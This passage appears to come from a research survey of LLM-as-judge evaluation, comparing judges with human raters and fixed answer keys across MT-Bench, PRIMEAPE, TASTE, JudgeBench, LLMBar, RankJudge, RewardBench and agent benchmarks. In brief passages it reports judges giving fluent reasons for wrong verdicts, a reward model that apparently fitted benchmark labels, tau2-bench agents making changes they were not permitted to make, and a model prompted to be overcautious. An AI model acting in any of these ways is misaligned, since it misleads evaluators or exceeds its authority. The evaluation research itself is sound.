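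The last three columns assume that the human labels divide equally between A, B and tie, as Norman and colleagues describe them. In the 2023 vote counts, people seem to have called a tie only about a fifth of the time. At that rate, chance agreement would be nearer 0.37 and Gemini's three-way agreement about 0.69, and ties would still account for nearly half the gap.

Chance correction matters less in a test with two equally common answers, because the gap between raw agreement and kappa ("deflation") adds little information beyond the error rate. Chance agreement in such a test is 0.5, so κ = 2p_o − 1, and the gap is p_o − (2p_o − 1) = 1 − p_o, which is the error rate. A judge that is right on 90% of items has a kappa of 0.80 and a gap of 10 points. In the RewardBench results, the gap is close to the error rate. GPT-5.4 was wrong on 6.0% of items and had a gap of 6.2 points, while Qwen 3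 8B was wrong on 17.1% and had a gap of 21.3 points.

The average gap falls from 38.6 points on MT-Bench to about 10 on RewardBench, mostly because judges make fewer errors on RewardBench and none of its reference verdicts are ties. Norman and colleagues instead attribute the larger gap on MT-Bench to balanced labels, which they say raise the agreement expected by chance. But chance agreement between two raters is lowest when the labels are balanced and rises as one label becomes more common.

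Kappa is still useful because it can show differences that raw agreement hides. Claude Sonnet 4 has higher raw agreement than GPT-5.4 but a lower kappa, probably because it handles ties worse. But a judge with a kappa near 0.5 isn't necessarily poor, because human experts reach about the same level with each other. Zheng and colleagues found that experts agreed on 63% of first-turn comparisons and 67% of second-turn comparisons with ties included, which gives kappas of about 0.45 and 0.50 if chance agreement is one third. By that standard, most of the 21 judges agree with a person about as well as another person does.

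### Agreement criterion by criterion

Unlike MT-Bench, which has only single overall votes, PRIMEAPE has a separate human verdict on each of five criteria, so it can show whether a judge recognises some qualities better than others. Mikhailov and colleagues used its 2,205 pairs to test twelve judges, from Phi-4-mini to GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. All twelve date from 2024 or 2025, so newer models may do better.

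In the main test, a judge read an instruction and two responses, then answered A, B or tie for each of the five criteria in a single call. The researchers scored each criterion by macro-F1, averaged over the seven languages, and counted a missing or unreadable verdict as an error. For comparison, they scored two rules that ignore the text, one that always answers "tie" and one that always gives the most common human label.

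| Criterion | Human verdicts that are ties | Best judge | Median of twelve judges | Most common label | Always "tie" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 42.7% | 58.5 | 49.1 | 23.0 | 15.0 |
| Naturalness | 38.4% | 40.2 | 34.3 | 26.8 | 17.2 |
| Truthfulness | 72.4% | 53.2 | 43.4 | 29.4 | 27.8 |
| Safety | 94.6% | 46.1 | 32.8 | 39.4 | 39.4 |
| Overall quality | 13.8% | 51.0 | 46.6 | 22.9 | 7.0 |

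Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best judge on the first four criteria and Qwen3-32B on overall quality. Gemini averaged 49.4 over the criteria, GPT-5 46.8 and Qwen3-32B 46.5.

The safety score is the hardest to interpret. Only about 120 of the pairs have a safer response, yet the labels A and B together carry two thirds of the weight in macro-F1. A few mistakes on these pairs can therefore lower a judge's score more than hundreds of correct ties raise it. Plain accuracy instead favours the most common label. The rule that always gives that label was right on 66.0% of verdicts over all five criteria, and only Gemini 2.5 Pro did better, at 68.8%. On macro-F1, however, nine of the twelve judges beat the same rule.

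Both measures show, however, that judges declare ties far less often than people do. When judging safety in Yoruba, three judges (GPT-4o-mini and two versions of LLaMA 70B) were right only 6% of the time because they almost always picked a winner. Such a judge would pick one of Sam's two emails as less harmful, even though a person would see no difference.

Relevance and naturalness are fairer to compare, because people called ties at similar rates on both. The best judge still scored 18 points lower on naturalness than on relevance. It beat always choosing the most common label by only 13 points on naturalness, compared with 36 on relevance. Judges seem much better at telling which response does what the user asked than which one sounds more human.

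Part of the difference may still come from how often ties occur in each language. In French, 95.1% of naturalness verdicts are ties, and always answering "tie" gives a macro-F1 of 48.8, while the best judge scored 32.9. The 48.8 is the average of an F1 of about 97.5 on "tie" and zero on one other label, so the French labels appear to include only two of the three possible answers. If all three occurred, always answering "tie" would score about 33. This makes macro-F1 hard to compare across languages. Judges scored highest in Hindi, with a median of 56.2 against 35.4 to 44.5 in the other languages, but Hindi annotators almost never called ties on naturalness or overall quality, which favors judges that rarely choose ties.

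A low score can also reflect formatting. LLaMA-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Phi-4-mini had the three lowest averages, and they gave usable verdicts only 63% to 74% of the time.

### Shared errors and majority votes

Mikhailov and colleagues tested whether letting several judges vote improves on a single judge. The five best judges together got a macro-F1 of 48.9, slightly below the 49.4 that Gemini 2.5 Pro scored alone. Larger panels did worse, with 46.5 for nine judges and 45.7 for all twelve. In theory, voting can raise accuracy if judges make their mistakes independently. The majority of five such judges, each right 70% of the time, would be right 84% of the time.

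The panels failed to help because the judges' mistakes overlap. When one of the top five judges was wrong, another was also wrong 69% of the time, compared with an overall error rate of 38%. The five agreed with each other more (kappa 0.46) than with the annotators (0.28), and the difference was larger on naturalness (0.47 against 0.24). On 8.9% of comparisons, all five agreed with each other but not with the annotator. Choosing judges from different companies would probably not solve this, since pairs from the same family agreed about as much as other pairs (0.30 and 0.29).

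Only one annotator labelled each pair, and a second person reviewed the label without judging the pair independently. When five models agree with each other but not with the annotator, the models may share a taste that people do not, or the annotator may have an unusual taste or have made a mistake. There is no way to tell which without a second independent label. In 57% of the unanimous errors, the models preferred one response where the annotator saw a tie, so many of these disagreements may be about how large a difference must be to count, not which response is better.

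Because PRIMEAPE has only one annotator, it also has no measure of how well people agree with each other. A macro-F1 of 40 on naturalness might be far below what a second person would score, or close to it.

### Prompt wording and the order of judges

Mikhailov and colleagues wrote three versions of the judging prompt, which differed in wording and output format. The same judge came first under all three prompts in only four of the 35 combinations of language and criterion. For naturalness and overall quality, the top judge changed with the prompt in every language.

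The full rankings changed less between prompts than the first places did. The average rank correlation between two prompts (Kendall's τ) was 0.59, so about 80% of pairs of judges kept the same order. Without the three judges that stayed at the bottom because they often gave unusable verdicts, τ was 0.47, or about 74% of pairs. A small lead for one judge over another may therefore be due as much to the prompt as to the judges. The researchers selected one prompt per language for the remaining tests using the same comparisons they then scored, which may make the selected prompts look slightly better than they would on new data.

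They also tested whether to ask about all criteria in one call or in separate calls, and whether to ask the judge for a written reason before each verdict. Without reasons, separate calls lowered macro-F1 by only 0.2 points on average. With reasons, separate calls scored 3.0 points lower than joint ones. A common rubric protocol uses a separate call for each criterion and has the judge write a critique first, so evaluators who follow it may get a lower macro-F1 than they would with joint calls.

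In joint calls, requiring reasons raised the average by 1.4 points, but most of the gain went to the three judges with formatting problems, which improved by 7.0 points as their share of usable verdicts rose. Six of the other nine did worse when they had to give reasons. These differences are small and come from one completion per judge, so they don't establish that giving reasons makes strong judges worse. They also don't support the idea that written explanations generally make verdicts more accurate.

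### Convincing reasons for wrong verdicts

Zheng and colleagues listed explanations among the advantages of LLM judges because people can use them to check the verdict. When a rater disagreed with GPT-4, the researchers showed the rater GPT-4's judgment. Raters considered it reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their own choice in 34%. GPT-4 may have noticed something the raters missed, or a fluent explanation may persuade people whether or not the verdict is right.

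PRIMEAPE makes the second possibility hard to dismiss. Mikhailov and colleagues showed human readers 390 judges' explanations in English, Norwegian and Urdu, without the instruction or the responses, and asked which verdict each explanation supported. When the judge's verdict differed from the annotator's, most of the explanations were coherent arguments for the wrong verdict. Readers could identify that verdict from 87% of them and the right one from only 2%. For the remaining 11%, they mostly could not tell.

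An explanation that matches its verdict is weak evidence that the verdict is correct. Suppose a judge writes that the warm reply to Priya sounds more like Sam because it thanks her and wishes everyone a lovely evening. The reasoning is clear and supports the verdict, but a reader would have to check Sam's old emails to find out that the verdict is wrong.

Explanations for correct verdicts covered an estimated 36% to 39% of the points in the annotators' own reasons, compared with 21% to 23% for wrong verdicts. These estimates come from a model that judges whether one text follows from another. The model is an imperfect measure, and nobody has checked its coverage scores against human judgments. Using the difference to catch errors would require human reasons for each item, and an evaluator who has those already has the human verdict.

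### Tasks on which judges match people poorly

LLM judges may agree with human raters more on general chat questions than on other tasks. In *LLMs instead of Human Judges?*, Bavaresco, Vecchi and colleagues (2025) made the broadest comparison across tasks, testing 11 judges on 20 language-processing tasks. According to Norman and colleagues, the study recommends checking a judge carefully against human annotations for the specific task before using it. Two studies of more specialised tasks show why this check is needed.

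*Style over Substance*, by Samanta, Shohan and colleagues, tested LLM judges on conversations between several people, in which speakers take turns, keep distinct personalities and have no fixed goal. Judges including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.0 Flash hardly agreed with human raters, with kappas of about 0.11 to 0.17. In a two-way choice with balanced answers, this would mean matching the human raters on roughly 56% to 58% of items. How bad that is depends on how well the human raters agreed with each other.

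Samanta and colleagues also ran controlled tests to find the cause. The judges detected when a conversation drifted far off topic, but they preferred utterances that sounded like an AI assistant over natural dialogue. In effect, they classified an utterance's style instead of assessing whether it fitted the conversation. This may also help explain the low naturalness scores in PRIMEAPE, where annotators chose the more human-like response, though Mikhailov and colleagues did not test that explanation.

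The second test, *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026), covers professional judgment. It tests whether models can predict which of two proposals for AI safety research experienced researchers would prefer. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in answer to 45 research questions. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field scored the proposals from 1 to 5, with four researchers covering each question. They first worked alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

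At first, individual researchers' preferences matched those of held-out colleagues 53% of the time, close to chance. Agreement was 68% for preferences that researchers still held with "strong" confidence after the discussion. In each of the final benchmark's 92 pairs of proposals, one researcher scored the two proposals at least two points apart and was strongly confident in both scores. Baig and colleagues estimate that another experienced researcher would share that preference 77% of the time.

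The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the human raters' preference 60% of the time at its highest reasoning effort and 48% at its lowest. The other models ranged from about 41% upwards, and none was clearly different from chance. With 92 pairs, the margin of error around 50% is about 10 percentage points, so even Fable 5's best result is only just distinguishable from guessing. The human estimate is also uncertain because it is based on 85 pairs and compares scores that different researchers gave to the two proposals.

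One likely cause, according to Baig and colleagues, is that the models focused on how well a proposal answered the research question that had prompted it, although the instructions told both people and models not to. Removing the question raised accuracy by 17 points on pairs written for the same question, but there were only 18 such pairs, so the gain was about three pairs.

A reader on the forum LessWrong objected that neither the researchers nor the models in *TASTE* had enough time or resources to form a considered opinion. According to the reader, the researchers had about ten minutes per proposal, including discussion, and the models wrote little and could not search the web. The study's schedule confirms the ten minutes, with 90 minutes of reading and 60 of discussion for every 15 proposals. The objection weakens the claim that the benchmark measures good research judgment, but it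 does less to explain why the models fail to predict quick judgments that researchers can predict from each other's scores.

### What agreement can certify when raters differ

Disagreement between raters puts a limit on any judge's score, and for MT-Bench it is possible to estimate where the limit lies. Suppose every comparison has a majority answer, which a randomly chosen rater gives with probability a. Two raters then agree with probability

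a² + (1 − a)²

The experts in 2023 agreed with each other on 81% of comparisons without ties. If each expert independently gives the majority answer with probability a, two experts agree with probability a² + (1 − a)². Setting this to 0.81 gives a ≈ 0.89, so a perfect judge, one that always gave the majority answer, would match individual raters 89% of the time.

The 89% limit assumes the most favourable case, in which every comparison is equally contentious. At the other extreme, raters might be unanimous on 62% of comparisons and split evenly on the other 38%. They would still agree with each other 81% of the time, but a perfect judge would also match them only 81% of the time. The true limit should lie between 81% and 89%. GPT-4's 85% in 2023 was already in this range, as are the figures for nearly all the judges that Norman and colleagues tested. MT-Bench therefore has little room to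 show that one strong judge is better than another, which would also explain why better models have not raised the figure.

Collecting several votes per item and comparing the judge with the majority would raise the limit on agreement if a real majority exists. Whether more votes help depends on why people disagree. Baig and colleagues recorded the researchers' discussions and sorted the disagreements by cause. In 32% of cases, someone had misread the proposal, both had found it confusing, or one did not know about earlier work. A second look can settle these disagreements. In another 44%, the researchers had different expectations about what would work, or they weighed importance, novelty and feasibility differently. More votes on such a pair show how many people hold each view, so a judge that sides with the majority has only predicted the more common opinion.

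Researchers can avoid much of the problem by keeping only the items on which people agree, but the score then covers only the easier part of the task. Most models in *TASTE* fail even there, on pairs where experts were confident and gave the two items very different scores. Passing such a test would not show that a judge can handle close cases, which are often the ones where an evaluator needs help.

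Someone ranking two chatbots over thousands of questions can tolerate many individual errors by the judge if they are random. Suppose people prefer chatbot A on 60% of questions, and an LLM judge agrees with them 70% of the time, whichever chatbot they prefer. The judge will prefer A on 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 54% of questions. It understates A's lead, but with enough questions it still puts A first. Zheng and colleagues found that each model's win rate was similar under human and LLM judges, even though the two often disagreed about individual answers.

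Errors that favor one side do not cancel like this. If a judge agrees with people 90% of the time when they prefer B but only 60% of the time when they prefer A, it will choose A on 40% of questions and rank B first. Asking more questions will only make the wrong ranking look more certain. This judge's overall agreement with people would be 72%, slightly higher than that of the judge with random errors.

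## Tests whose correct verdict is fixed in advance

When raters disagree, a judge that disagrees with one of them may not be mistaken. Some researchers avoid this problem by building pairs of responses in which one is right and the other wrong by design.

### One JudgeBench item, from question to score

*JudgeBench* starts from difficult tests that already have an answer key or a program to check answers. They cover college exams, logic puzzles, competition mathematics and programming contests. One question concerns a noisy communication channel whose output power is limited to 2 and whose noise has a power of 1. The task is to find the channel's capacity in bits, which is

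C = ½ log₂(1 + S/N)

where S is the signal power and N the noise power. The output contains both signal and noise, so S = 2 − 1 = 1 and C = 0.5, as in the answer key.

GPT-4o answered each question several times. In one answer to this question, it subtracted the noise power from the output power and got 0.5. In another, it treated the whole output power as signal and got ½ log₂ 3, or about 0.7925. Both answers use the right formula and read much alike, so a judge has to find the error in the reasoning.

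The researchers dropped questions that GPT-4o always got right or always got wrong. For each remaining question, they paired a right answer with a wrong one. GPT-4o-mini checked the grading, and the researchers discarded any answer on which it disagreed with the automatic checker. These disagreements usually came from formatting errors, which a judge could have used as a shortcut. This left 350 pairs. A second set contains 270 pairs of answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

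A judge sees each pair twice, with the order swapped the second time. It gets the channel item right if it picks the 0.5 answer both times, or picks it once and calls a tie once. Two ties count as an error, and so does picking whichever answer comes first both times.

Taking both answers from one model keeps their style similar, but it makes the pairs especially hard for that model to judge. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 64.3% on GPT-4o's pairs and 44.8% on its own. Judging ability also closely follows problem-solving ability. GPT-4o solved 54.6% of the questions and judged 56.6% of the pairs correctly, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 64.6% and judged 64.3% correctly. Code was an exception, since Claude solved 88.1% of the programming problems but judged only 64.3% of those pairs correctly. A high score therefore mostly means that a model can work out the answer, which helps little with judging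 style, such as deciding which email sounds like a particular person.

### Fluent answers to the wrong instruction

LLMBar contains 419 instruction-following pairs. Zeng and colleagues took 100 "natural" ones from existing datasets and edited them until one response was clearly better. The other 319 are adversarial.

The largest adversarial group, with 134 pairs, takes each wrong response from a similar instruction in the same dataset. Suppose the instruction is to decline Priya's invitation, and the similar one is to move a dinner to another week. A weak model answers the first with a plain refusal, and a stronger source answers the second with a graceful email proposing a new date. The benchmark presents both emails as responses to the first instruction, so only the refusal is correct. For another 92 pairs, GPT-4 wrote the similar instruction. The researchers also asked GPT-4 directly for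 responses that looked good but were wrong. This worked less well because most of its attempts were either correct or obviously bad.

ChatGPT then judged every adversarial candidate eight times, using four prompts with the two responses in both orders. Zeng and colleagues removed the pairs it mostly got right and checked the rest by hand, so ChatGPT's low scores result partly from this selection.

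With a plain prompt, GPT-4 was right on 73.1% of adversarial comparisons. The best prompt raised this to 82.8% by adding general rules, criteria that GPT-4 wrote for each instruction and a reference answer of its own. Human experts agreed with each other on 95% of a sample of 60 adversarial pairs. Two reward models from 2023 scored about 70% on the natural pairs but only 31% and 38% on the adversarial ones, where guessing would score 50%. They probably scored the wrong responses higher because those responses were more polished. Asking GPT-4 to reason before its verdict lowered its score from 80.8% to 76.6%, and Zeng and colleagues observed that the reasoning often favoured the superficially better response.

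### One flaw in one turn

A judge can pick the right response for a bad reason, and neither JudgeBench nor LLMBar would detect this. Each item in *RankJudge* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) has two conversations about the same source document, such as a research paper or a company's annual report. One conversation contains a single flaw in one turn. The judge gets credit only if it correctly names the worse conversation, the turn and the type of flaw.

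There are seven types of flaw, including contradicting an earlier answer, inventing an answer that the document does not contain and forgetting an instruction from an earlier turn. The assistant has the same chance to make the mistake in both conversations. If the flaw is an invented answer, the user in both asks something the document cannot answer, and in the better conversation the assistant admits this, so a judge can't find the flawed one just by looking for the trick question.

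GPT-5.5 wrote and checked 1,200 pairs. The checks removed 379, mostly because a conversation did not follow its plan or because the document did not support a claim outside the flawed turn. Tang and colleagues then removed 118 pairs on which all 21 judges got the same result, 17 that people had found faulty or ambiguous, and the hardest 5% of the remainder, where a human audit had found most of the bad labels. That left 652 pairs. Removing the hardest pairs makes the labels more accurate, but it may also remove valid pairs that only the best judges get right.

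In *RankJudge*, Gemini 3.1 Pro ranked first of the 21 judges and GPT-5.5 second. When Claude Opus 4.7 wrote the conversations instead, GPT-5.5 fell to seventh and Opus 4.7 rose from eleventh to third, while the other 19 judges kept almost the same order. Models therefore did better on items they wrote, the opposite of the JudgeBench result. This is probably because JudgeBench collects a model's unintended mistakes, whereas in *RankJudge* the model inserts a flaw on purpose and may recognise its own idea of what that flaw looks like. With either benchmark, an evaluator should give less weight to the score of the model that generated the test.

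### How fast the scores moved

*JudgeBench* reported that many strong models did only slightly better than random guessing. GPT-4o scored 50.9% with a plain prompt and 56.6% with a more elaborate one, and most models trained as judges scored below 41%. Models with built-in reasoning scored higher, with o1-preview at 75.4% and o3-mini at 80.9% on its highest effort setting.

In Norman and colleagues' April 2026 results, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 96.4%, Claude Opus 4.6 95.6% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 92.0%, even with built-in reasoning off or restricted. GPT-5.4 scored 81.2% under the same restriction. It might do better with reasoning on, since o3-mini scored ten points higher at its highest reasoning effort than at its lowest.

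The two sets of figures are not directly comparable, because Norman and colleagues scored one verdict per pair, while *JudgeBench* required consistency across two verdicts, one for each order. GPT-4o-mini scored 50.0% under the two-order rule and 67.6% under the single-order one. In a separate test, it changed its verdict on 38% of pairs when the order changed. Half of those flips would count as correct in a single-order test, and adding those 19 points to 50.0% gives 69%, close to the reported 67.6% even though the prompts differed.

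*JudgeBench* also puts random guessing at 50%, although under its two-order rule a judge that guessed independently in each order would score only 25%. GPT-4o's 50.9% was still a poor result, but some of its errors may have come from inconsistency rather than from failing to see which answer was better.

Most of the improvement since then is real. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Opus 4.6 changed their verdicts on only about 2% of JudgeBench pairs when the responses swapped order, so the stricter rule would lower each model's score by about one point.

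It is less clear which of the two is ahead. Gemini leads on accuracy, but Opus leads on kappa, with 0.875 against 0.841. If the two possible answers are equally common, Gemini's accuracy of 96.4% should give a kappa of about 0.93. The accuracy calculation probably leaves out some items that the kappa includes, perhaps those on which Gemini gave no clear winner. Under the same assumption, the kappas correspond to accuracies of about 92% for Gemini and 94% for Opus.

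### The same judges under votes and answer keys

The 21 judges rank quite differently on MT-Bench, where the reference verdicts are human votes, than on JudgeBench. The table shows eight of them, ordered by kappa.

| Judge | MT-Bench rank (kappa) | JudgeBench rank (kappa) | JudgeBench accuracy | RewardBench rank (kappa) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 (0.511) | 2 (0.841) | 96.4% | 1 (0.898) |
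| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2 (0.489) | 1 (0.875) | 95.6% | 4 (0.879) |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 3 (0.486) | 13 (0.545) | 79.1% | 12 (0.826) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 5 (0.465) | 20 (0.283) | 66.4% | 17 (0.769) |
| GPT-5.4 | 7 (0.457) | 9 (0.606) | 81.2% | 5 (0.879) |
| GPT-4o | 8 (0.451) | 18 (0.309) | 66.7% | 18 (0.745) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15 (0.435) | 7 (0.653) | 83.1% | 6 (0.873) |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 17 (0.430) | 5 (0.715) | 86.8% | 10 (0.834) |

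Llama 3.3 70B drops 15 places and MiniMax M2.7 gains 12. An evaluator who chose Llama because it ranks fifth on MT-Bench would have a judge that gets a third of JudgeBench pairs wrong.

The gap between the best and worst judges' kappas is also much wider on JudgeBench (60.4 points) than on MT-Bench (13.5) or RewardBench (28.2). On MT-Bench, only 3.3 points separate the fifth-place judge from the sixteenth, and each kappa, based on 2,391 comparisons, has a margin of error of nearly 3 points either way, so some of the reshuffling comes from noise in the MT-Bench ranks.

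Noise may not be the whole explanation, though. Spearman's rank correlation, calculated from the published ranks, is 0.89 between JudgeBench and RewardBench but only about 0.50 between MT-Bench and each of them. The two tests with fixed answers rank judges similarly, even though RewardBench also covers chat and safety. This fits the view that people reward something besides correctness when they vote. Style is an obvious candidate, but the ranks alone aren't enough to identify the cause.

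### When the fixed verdict is wrong

A reference verdict that follows from how researchers built an item can still be wrong. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, looked for such mistakes in seven benchmarks by collecting answers from 114 models. Stronger models are normally more likely than weaker ones to match the reference verdict, so they flagged items as suspect when the stronger models were less likely to match it. GPT-5.4, drawing on the judgments of several strong models, rated about 81% of the flagged items as wrong or debatable, compared with 3% of the others. Errors that strong models share could affect these ratings.

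The share of flagged items varies with the method of construction:

| Items | Source of the reference verdict | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench, reasoning | Code tests and checked solutions | under 1% |
| JudgeBench, knowledge | Exam answer key | 14% |
| RewardBench 2, precise instruction following | A program checks one constraint | 21% |
| RM-Bench, hard chat | Factual errors planted in a good answer | 32% |

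The fixed verdict on an instruction-following item can be wrong when one response obeys the letter of a constraint and another serves the user better. In RM-Bench's hard chat items, the correct response is short and the flawed one is long and detailed. Land and Bikel found that the short response's lack of detail can be a bigger defect than the error planted in the long one. The design depends on style changes leaving quality unchanged, which may not hold when an answer is cut to a few lines.

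Across JudgeBench, they flagged 21 of 249 pairs. If 81% of those have bad labels, about 7% of all the labels are bad, and a perfect judge would score about 93%. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Opus 4.6 both scored higher than that. The labels may be better in the 350 pairs that Norman and colleagues used, or the models may make some of the same errors as the answer key, but differences of a point or two among the top scores now mean very little.

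Bad labels can also help reveal that a model has learned the benchmark. One reward model, Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B, agreed with 78% of the flagged verdicts on preference benchmarks, compared with 38% for its peers. Land and Bikel suggest that its training data may have overlapped with the benchmarks, or that its developers tuned it too closely to them. They could not check because the training data is not public.

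### Safety pairs

In the safety pairs of Lambert and colleagues, the right response refuses a harmful request or answers a harmless one. RM-Bench applies the same rule to 284 harmful prompts and 157 harmless ones, and *Patterning in Practice* (2026) gives "How to kill an enemy in Video Game?" as a harmless example. Liu and colleagues report that the wrong response to a harmful prompt comes from a Llama model without safety training, and that the wrong response to a harmless one comes from GPT-4o instructed to be overcautious. For harmful prompts, the right and wrong responses come from different models, so a judge might partly be recognising which model wrote the text.

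Malik and colleagues took the safety prompts for RewardBench 2 from CoCoNot, a dataset about when models should not comply, and used GPT-4o to apply the written rubrics. Land and Bikel say that people verified roughly half of these items, which conflicts with the full human check described earlier.

The newer safety items are harder. Land and Bikel removed 185 of the 583 items in RewardBench's safety section before their analysis, mostly because every generative model gave the same answer. They removed only 9 of 337 from RewardBench 2. *Reward Auditor* (2025) tested reward models on perturbed versions of safety items and found weaknesses in nearly all the models. It found far more weaknesses with items from RewardBench 2 than with items from RM-Bench.

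A rule about refusing leaves out most of what distinguishes one safe response from another. It can't rank two refusals, even if one lectures the user and the other politely suggests a safer alternative. Nor can it rank two answers to a borderline question, even if one contains much more dangerous detail. It also doesn't cover responses that help with part of a request and decline the rest. A judge could therefore score 100% on these pairs and still be unable to rank two refusals by tone.

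### Fixed verdicts for agents

For agents, a program can compare what the agent did with what it should have done. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, Im (2026) used this method on tau2-bench, a test of models that use tools to read and change data. In 11 episodes, the agent made a change it was not allowed to make. An LLM judge passed 10 or 11 of them, even with the policy document in its prompt. Eleven episodes is a small sample, but a judge that usually caught such errors would be very unlikely to miss ten.

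*AgentJudgeBench* (Verma, Saha and colleagues, August 2026) is the broader test, with 3,808 workflows in which a model receives a request and 8 to 19 tools, then plans which tools to call and in what order. A program scores the plan against a correct one on four measures: choice of tools, parameters, order and coverage of the request. The judge gives the same plan 0, 0.5 or 1 on each measure. Alignment is 100% minus the average distance between the two sets of scores, so if the program gives 0.75 and the judge gives 1, alignment is 75%.

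Verma and colleagues report that on hard requests without the correct plan in the prompt, all six judges, from an open model with 20 billion parameters to GPT-5.4, scored between 77% and 82%. They attribute this ceiling mainly to the difficulty of the task and say that a more capable judge would not overcome it. Results for individual combinations of judge and planning model ranged from 69.0% to 84.6%.

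This figure is not the share of plans that judges assessed correctly. The prompt told judges to start from full marks, and a judge that gave every plan full marks would have an alignment equal to the plans' average score from the program, whatever its ability. The judges gave identical scores 92.6% of the time in this condition, which Verma and colleagues attribute to the prompt. When they changed the starting mark to 0.5, alignment rose by at most 1 point for the three best planning models but by 4 to 6 points for the two weakest. The narrow band is therefore good evidence that judges find few errors without a reference, but weaker evidence of a limit on what any judge could do.

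Showing the correct plan didn't always help. Averaged over all conditions, it lowered alignment by 3.9 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 1.5 for GPT-5.4, apparently because they marked down plans that reached the same result in a different order. The program similarly penalises harmless extra parameters, and on that measure it agreed with a human annotator only 82.5% of the time, compared with at least 92.5% on the other three measures.

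### What can be fixed about style

JudgeBench samples several answers and sorts them into right and wrong. This works for arithmetic because whether a sum is correct doesn't depend on the reader. The procedure can't be applied to writing quality because readers can disagree about whether a sentence is flat, and there is no answer key for "better written".

Researchers could try to fix the verdict by making one text worse on purpose, but *RankJudge* shows how difficult that is. One of the seven flaws it uses, "disorganized", affects only how correct content is arranged. In one pair, both assistants correct the same three misunderstandings about a machine learning paper. The better one opens with the correction the user most needs, while the other opens with a minor technical detail and reaches the main point halfway through.

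GPT-5.5 wrote 174 pairs with this flaw, and 130 failed a single check, typically because the supposedly disorganised turn was still clear. More drastic shuffling tended to drop or distort a fact, which turned the flaw into a different one. Only 30 pairs (17.2%) were kept, compared with 81.9% for unnecessary refusals. Making a paragraph that is clearly less graceful but otherwise equal is likely to be even harder than making one that is clearly worse organised.

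The surviving pairs were also among the hardest to judge. *RankJudge* rates judges and items on one scale, as in chess, where a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one. Claude Opus 4.7 is rated 1510, the typical disorganised pair 1475 and the typical pair with an invented answer 849. The model should therefore judge about 55% of the disorganised pairs correctly, and about 98% of the pairs with an invented answer.

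Some properties of style do have answers that researchers can record or count:

| Property | How to fix the answer | What the answer leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Authorship | Keep a record of who wrote each text | Whether the text is typical of its author |
| Human or machine origin | Keep a record of the source | Whether the text sounds human |
| Countable features, such as length or a required sign-off | Check with a program | Whether the feature suits the text |
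| Requested tone | Keep the instruction given to the writer | Whether the writer achieved the tone |
| Order of the same facts | Rearrange a text and check that no fact changed | Whether readers mind |

The correct verdict is easiest to fix in advance for countable features. *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (2023) presents a benchmark of instructions that a program can verify, such as ending an email with a postscript. The same approach could test whether a judge notices that a writer, Sam, never uses exclamation marks and always signs off with "Regards". Passing would show that the judge pays attention to detail, but a draft could have both features and still not sound like Sam.

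Authorship attribution comes closest to testing whether a judge can distinguish styles, but it does so indirectly because people sometimes depart from their usual style. If Sam sent Priya an unusually warm email, a judge that attributed it to someone else would be marked wrong even if it had described Sam's usual style correctly. Such cases matter less in a test with many texts by each author.

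## Controlled experiments on bias

When a judge gets a fixed-answer item wrong, the score does not show whether the judge missed a mistake or something irrelevant, such as the order of the responses, swayed it. In *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) call the first an error and the second a bias. For example, a judge that accepts 7 as the square root of 36 makes an error, but if it accepts 7 only when the answer comes with a heading and bold type, it has a bias.

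To find biases, researchers hold the quality of the responses fixed, change one feature and count how many verdicts change. Suppose a judge has to say which of two curt emails to Priya explains why Sam can't come, and it correctly picks the one that gives the reason. If adding "I hope you all have a lovely evening" to the other email reverses the verdict, the warm sentence is the likely cause, because nothing else changed.

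The results come in different units. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) mostly uses pairs of equally good responses, so the right verdict is a tie. Its score is the share of verdicts for one kind of response minus the share for the other, and ranges from −1 to 1. A judge that picks the formatted version in 70 of 100 pairs, the plain one in 20 and a tie in 10 scores +0.50. Zhou and colleagues start with pairs in which one response is better and measure the share of correct verdicts that become wrong after the change. If a judge is right on 200 pairs before the change and wrong on 30 of them after it, the rate is 15%. Some of those 30 verdicts might have changed anyway, because a judge's output varies between runs, and the rate does not correct for this.

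### Position

Soumik showed five judges pairs of identical responses and found position bias scores of 0.04 or less, which the study calls negligible. Norman and colleagues showed judges real pairs from MT-Bench in both orders and measured how far the first response's share of wins was from 50%, with results from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B. Both studies tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, and Norman and colleagues put its bias at 0.125. If there are no ties, that equals 0.25 on Soumik's scale, at least six times what Soumik found. A likely reason for the difference is that a judge can easily see that two identical texts deserve a tie. A low score on identical texts is therefore weak evidence of how the judge treats different answers of similar quality.

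Both measures record only the overall lean towards one position. Let f₁ be the share of pairs in which the first response wins in both orders, and f₂ the share in which the second does. With no ties,

lean = |f₁ − f₂| / 2, and flip rate = f₁ + f₂

A judge with f₁ = f₂ = 20% has no lean, but 40% of its verdicts depend on the order. Qwen 3 8B had a lean of 0.192, so at least 38% of its verdicts changed with the order, even though its test-retest reliability was 0.992.

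In PRIMEAPE, Mikhailov and colleagues scored each verdict +1 if the judge chose the first response, −1 if it chose the second and 0 for a tie. The twelve judges averaged +0.14, favoring the first response on average. Qwen3-32B and Claude Sonnet 4 both scored close to zero, but when the order of the responses was swapped, Claude kept its verdict 87% of the time and Qwen only 68%.

Naturalness had the lowest position score of the five criteria, +0.06, compared with +0.20 for relevance, but order affected decisions on both about equally often. The same position won in both orders in 21.8% of naturalness decisions and 20.8% of relevance decisions. The naturalness score was lower because the second position took a larger share of these wins than it did on relevance, offsetting more of the first position's wins.

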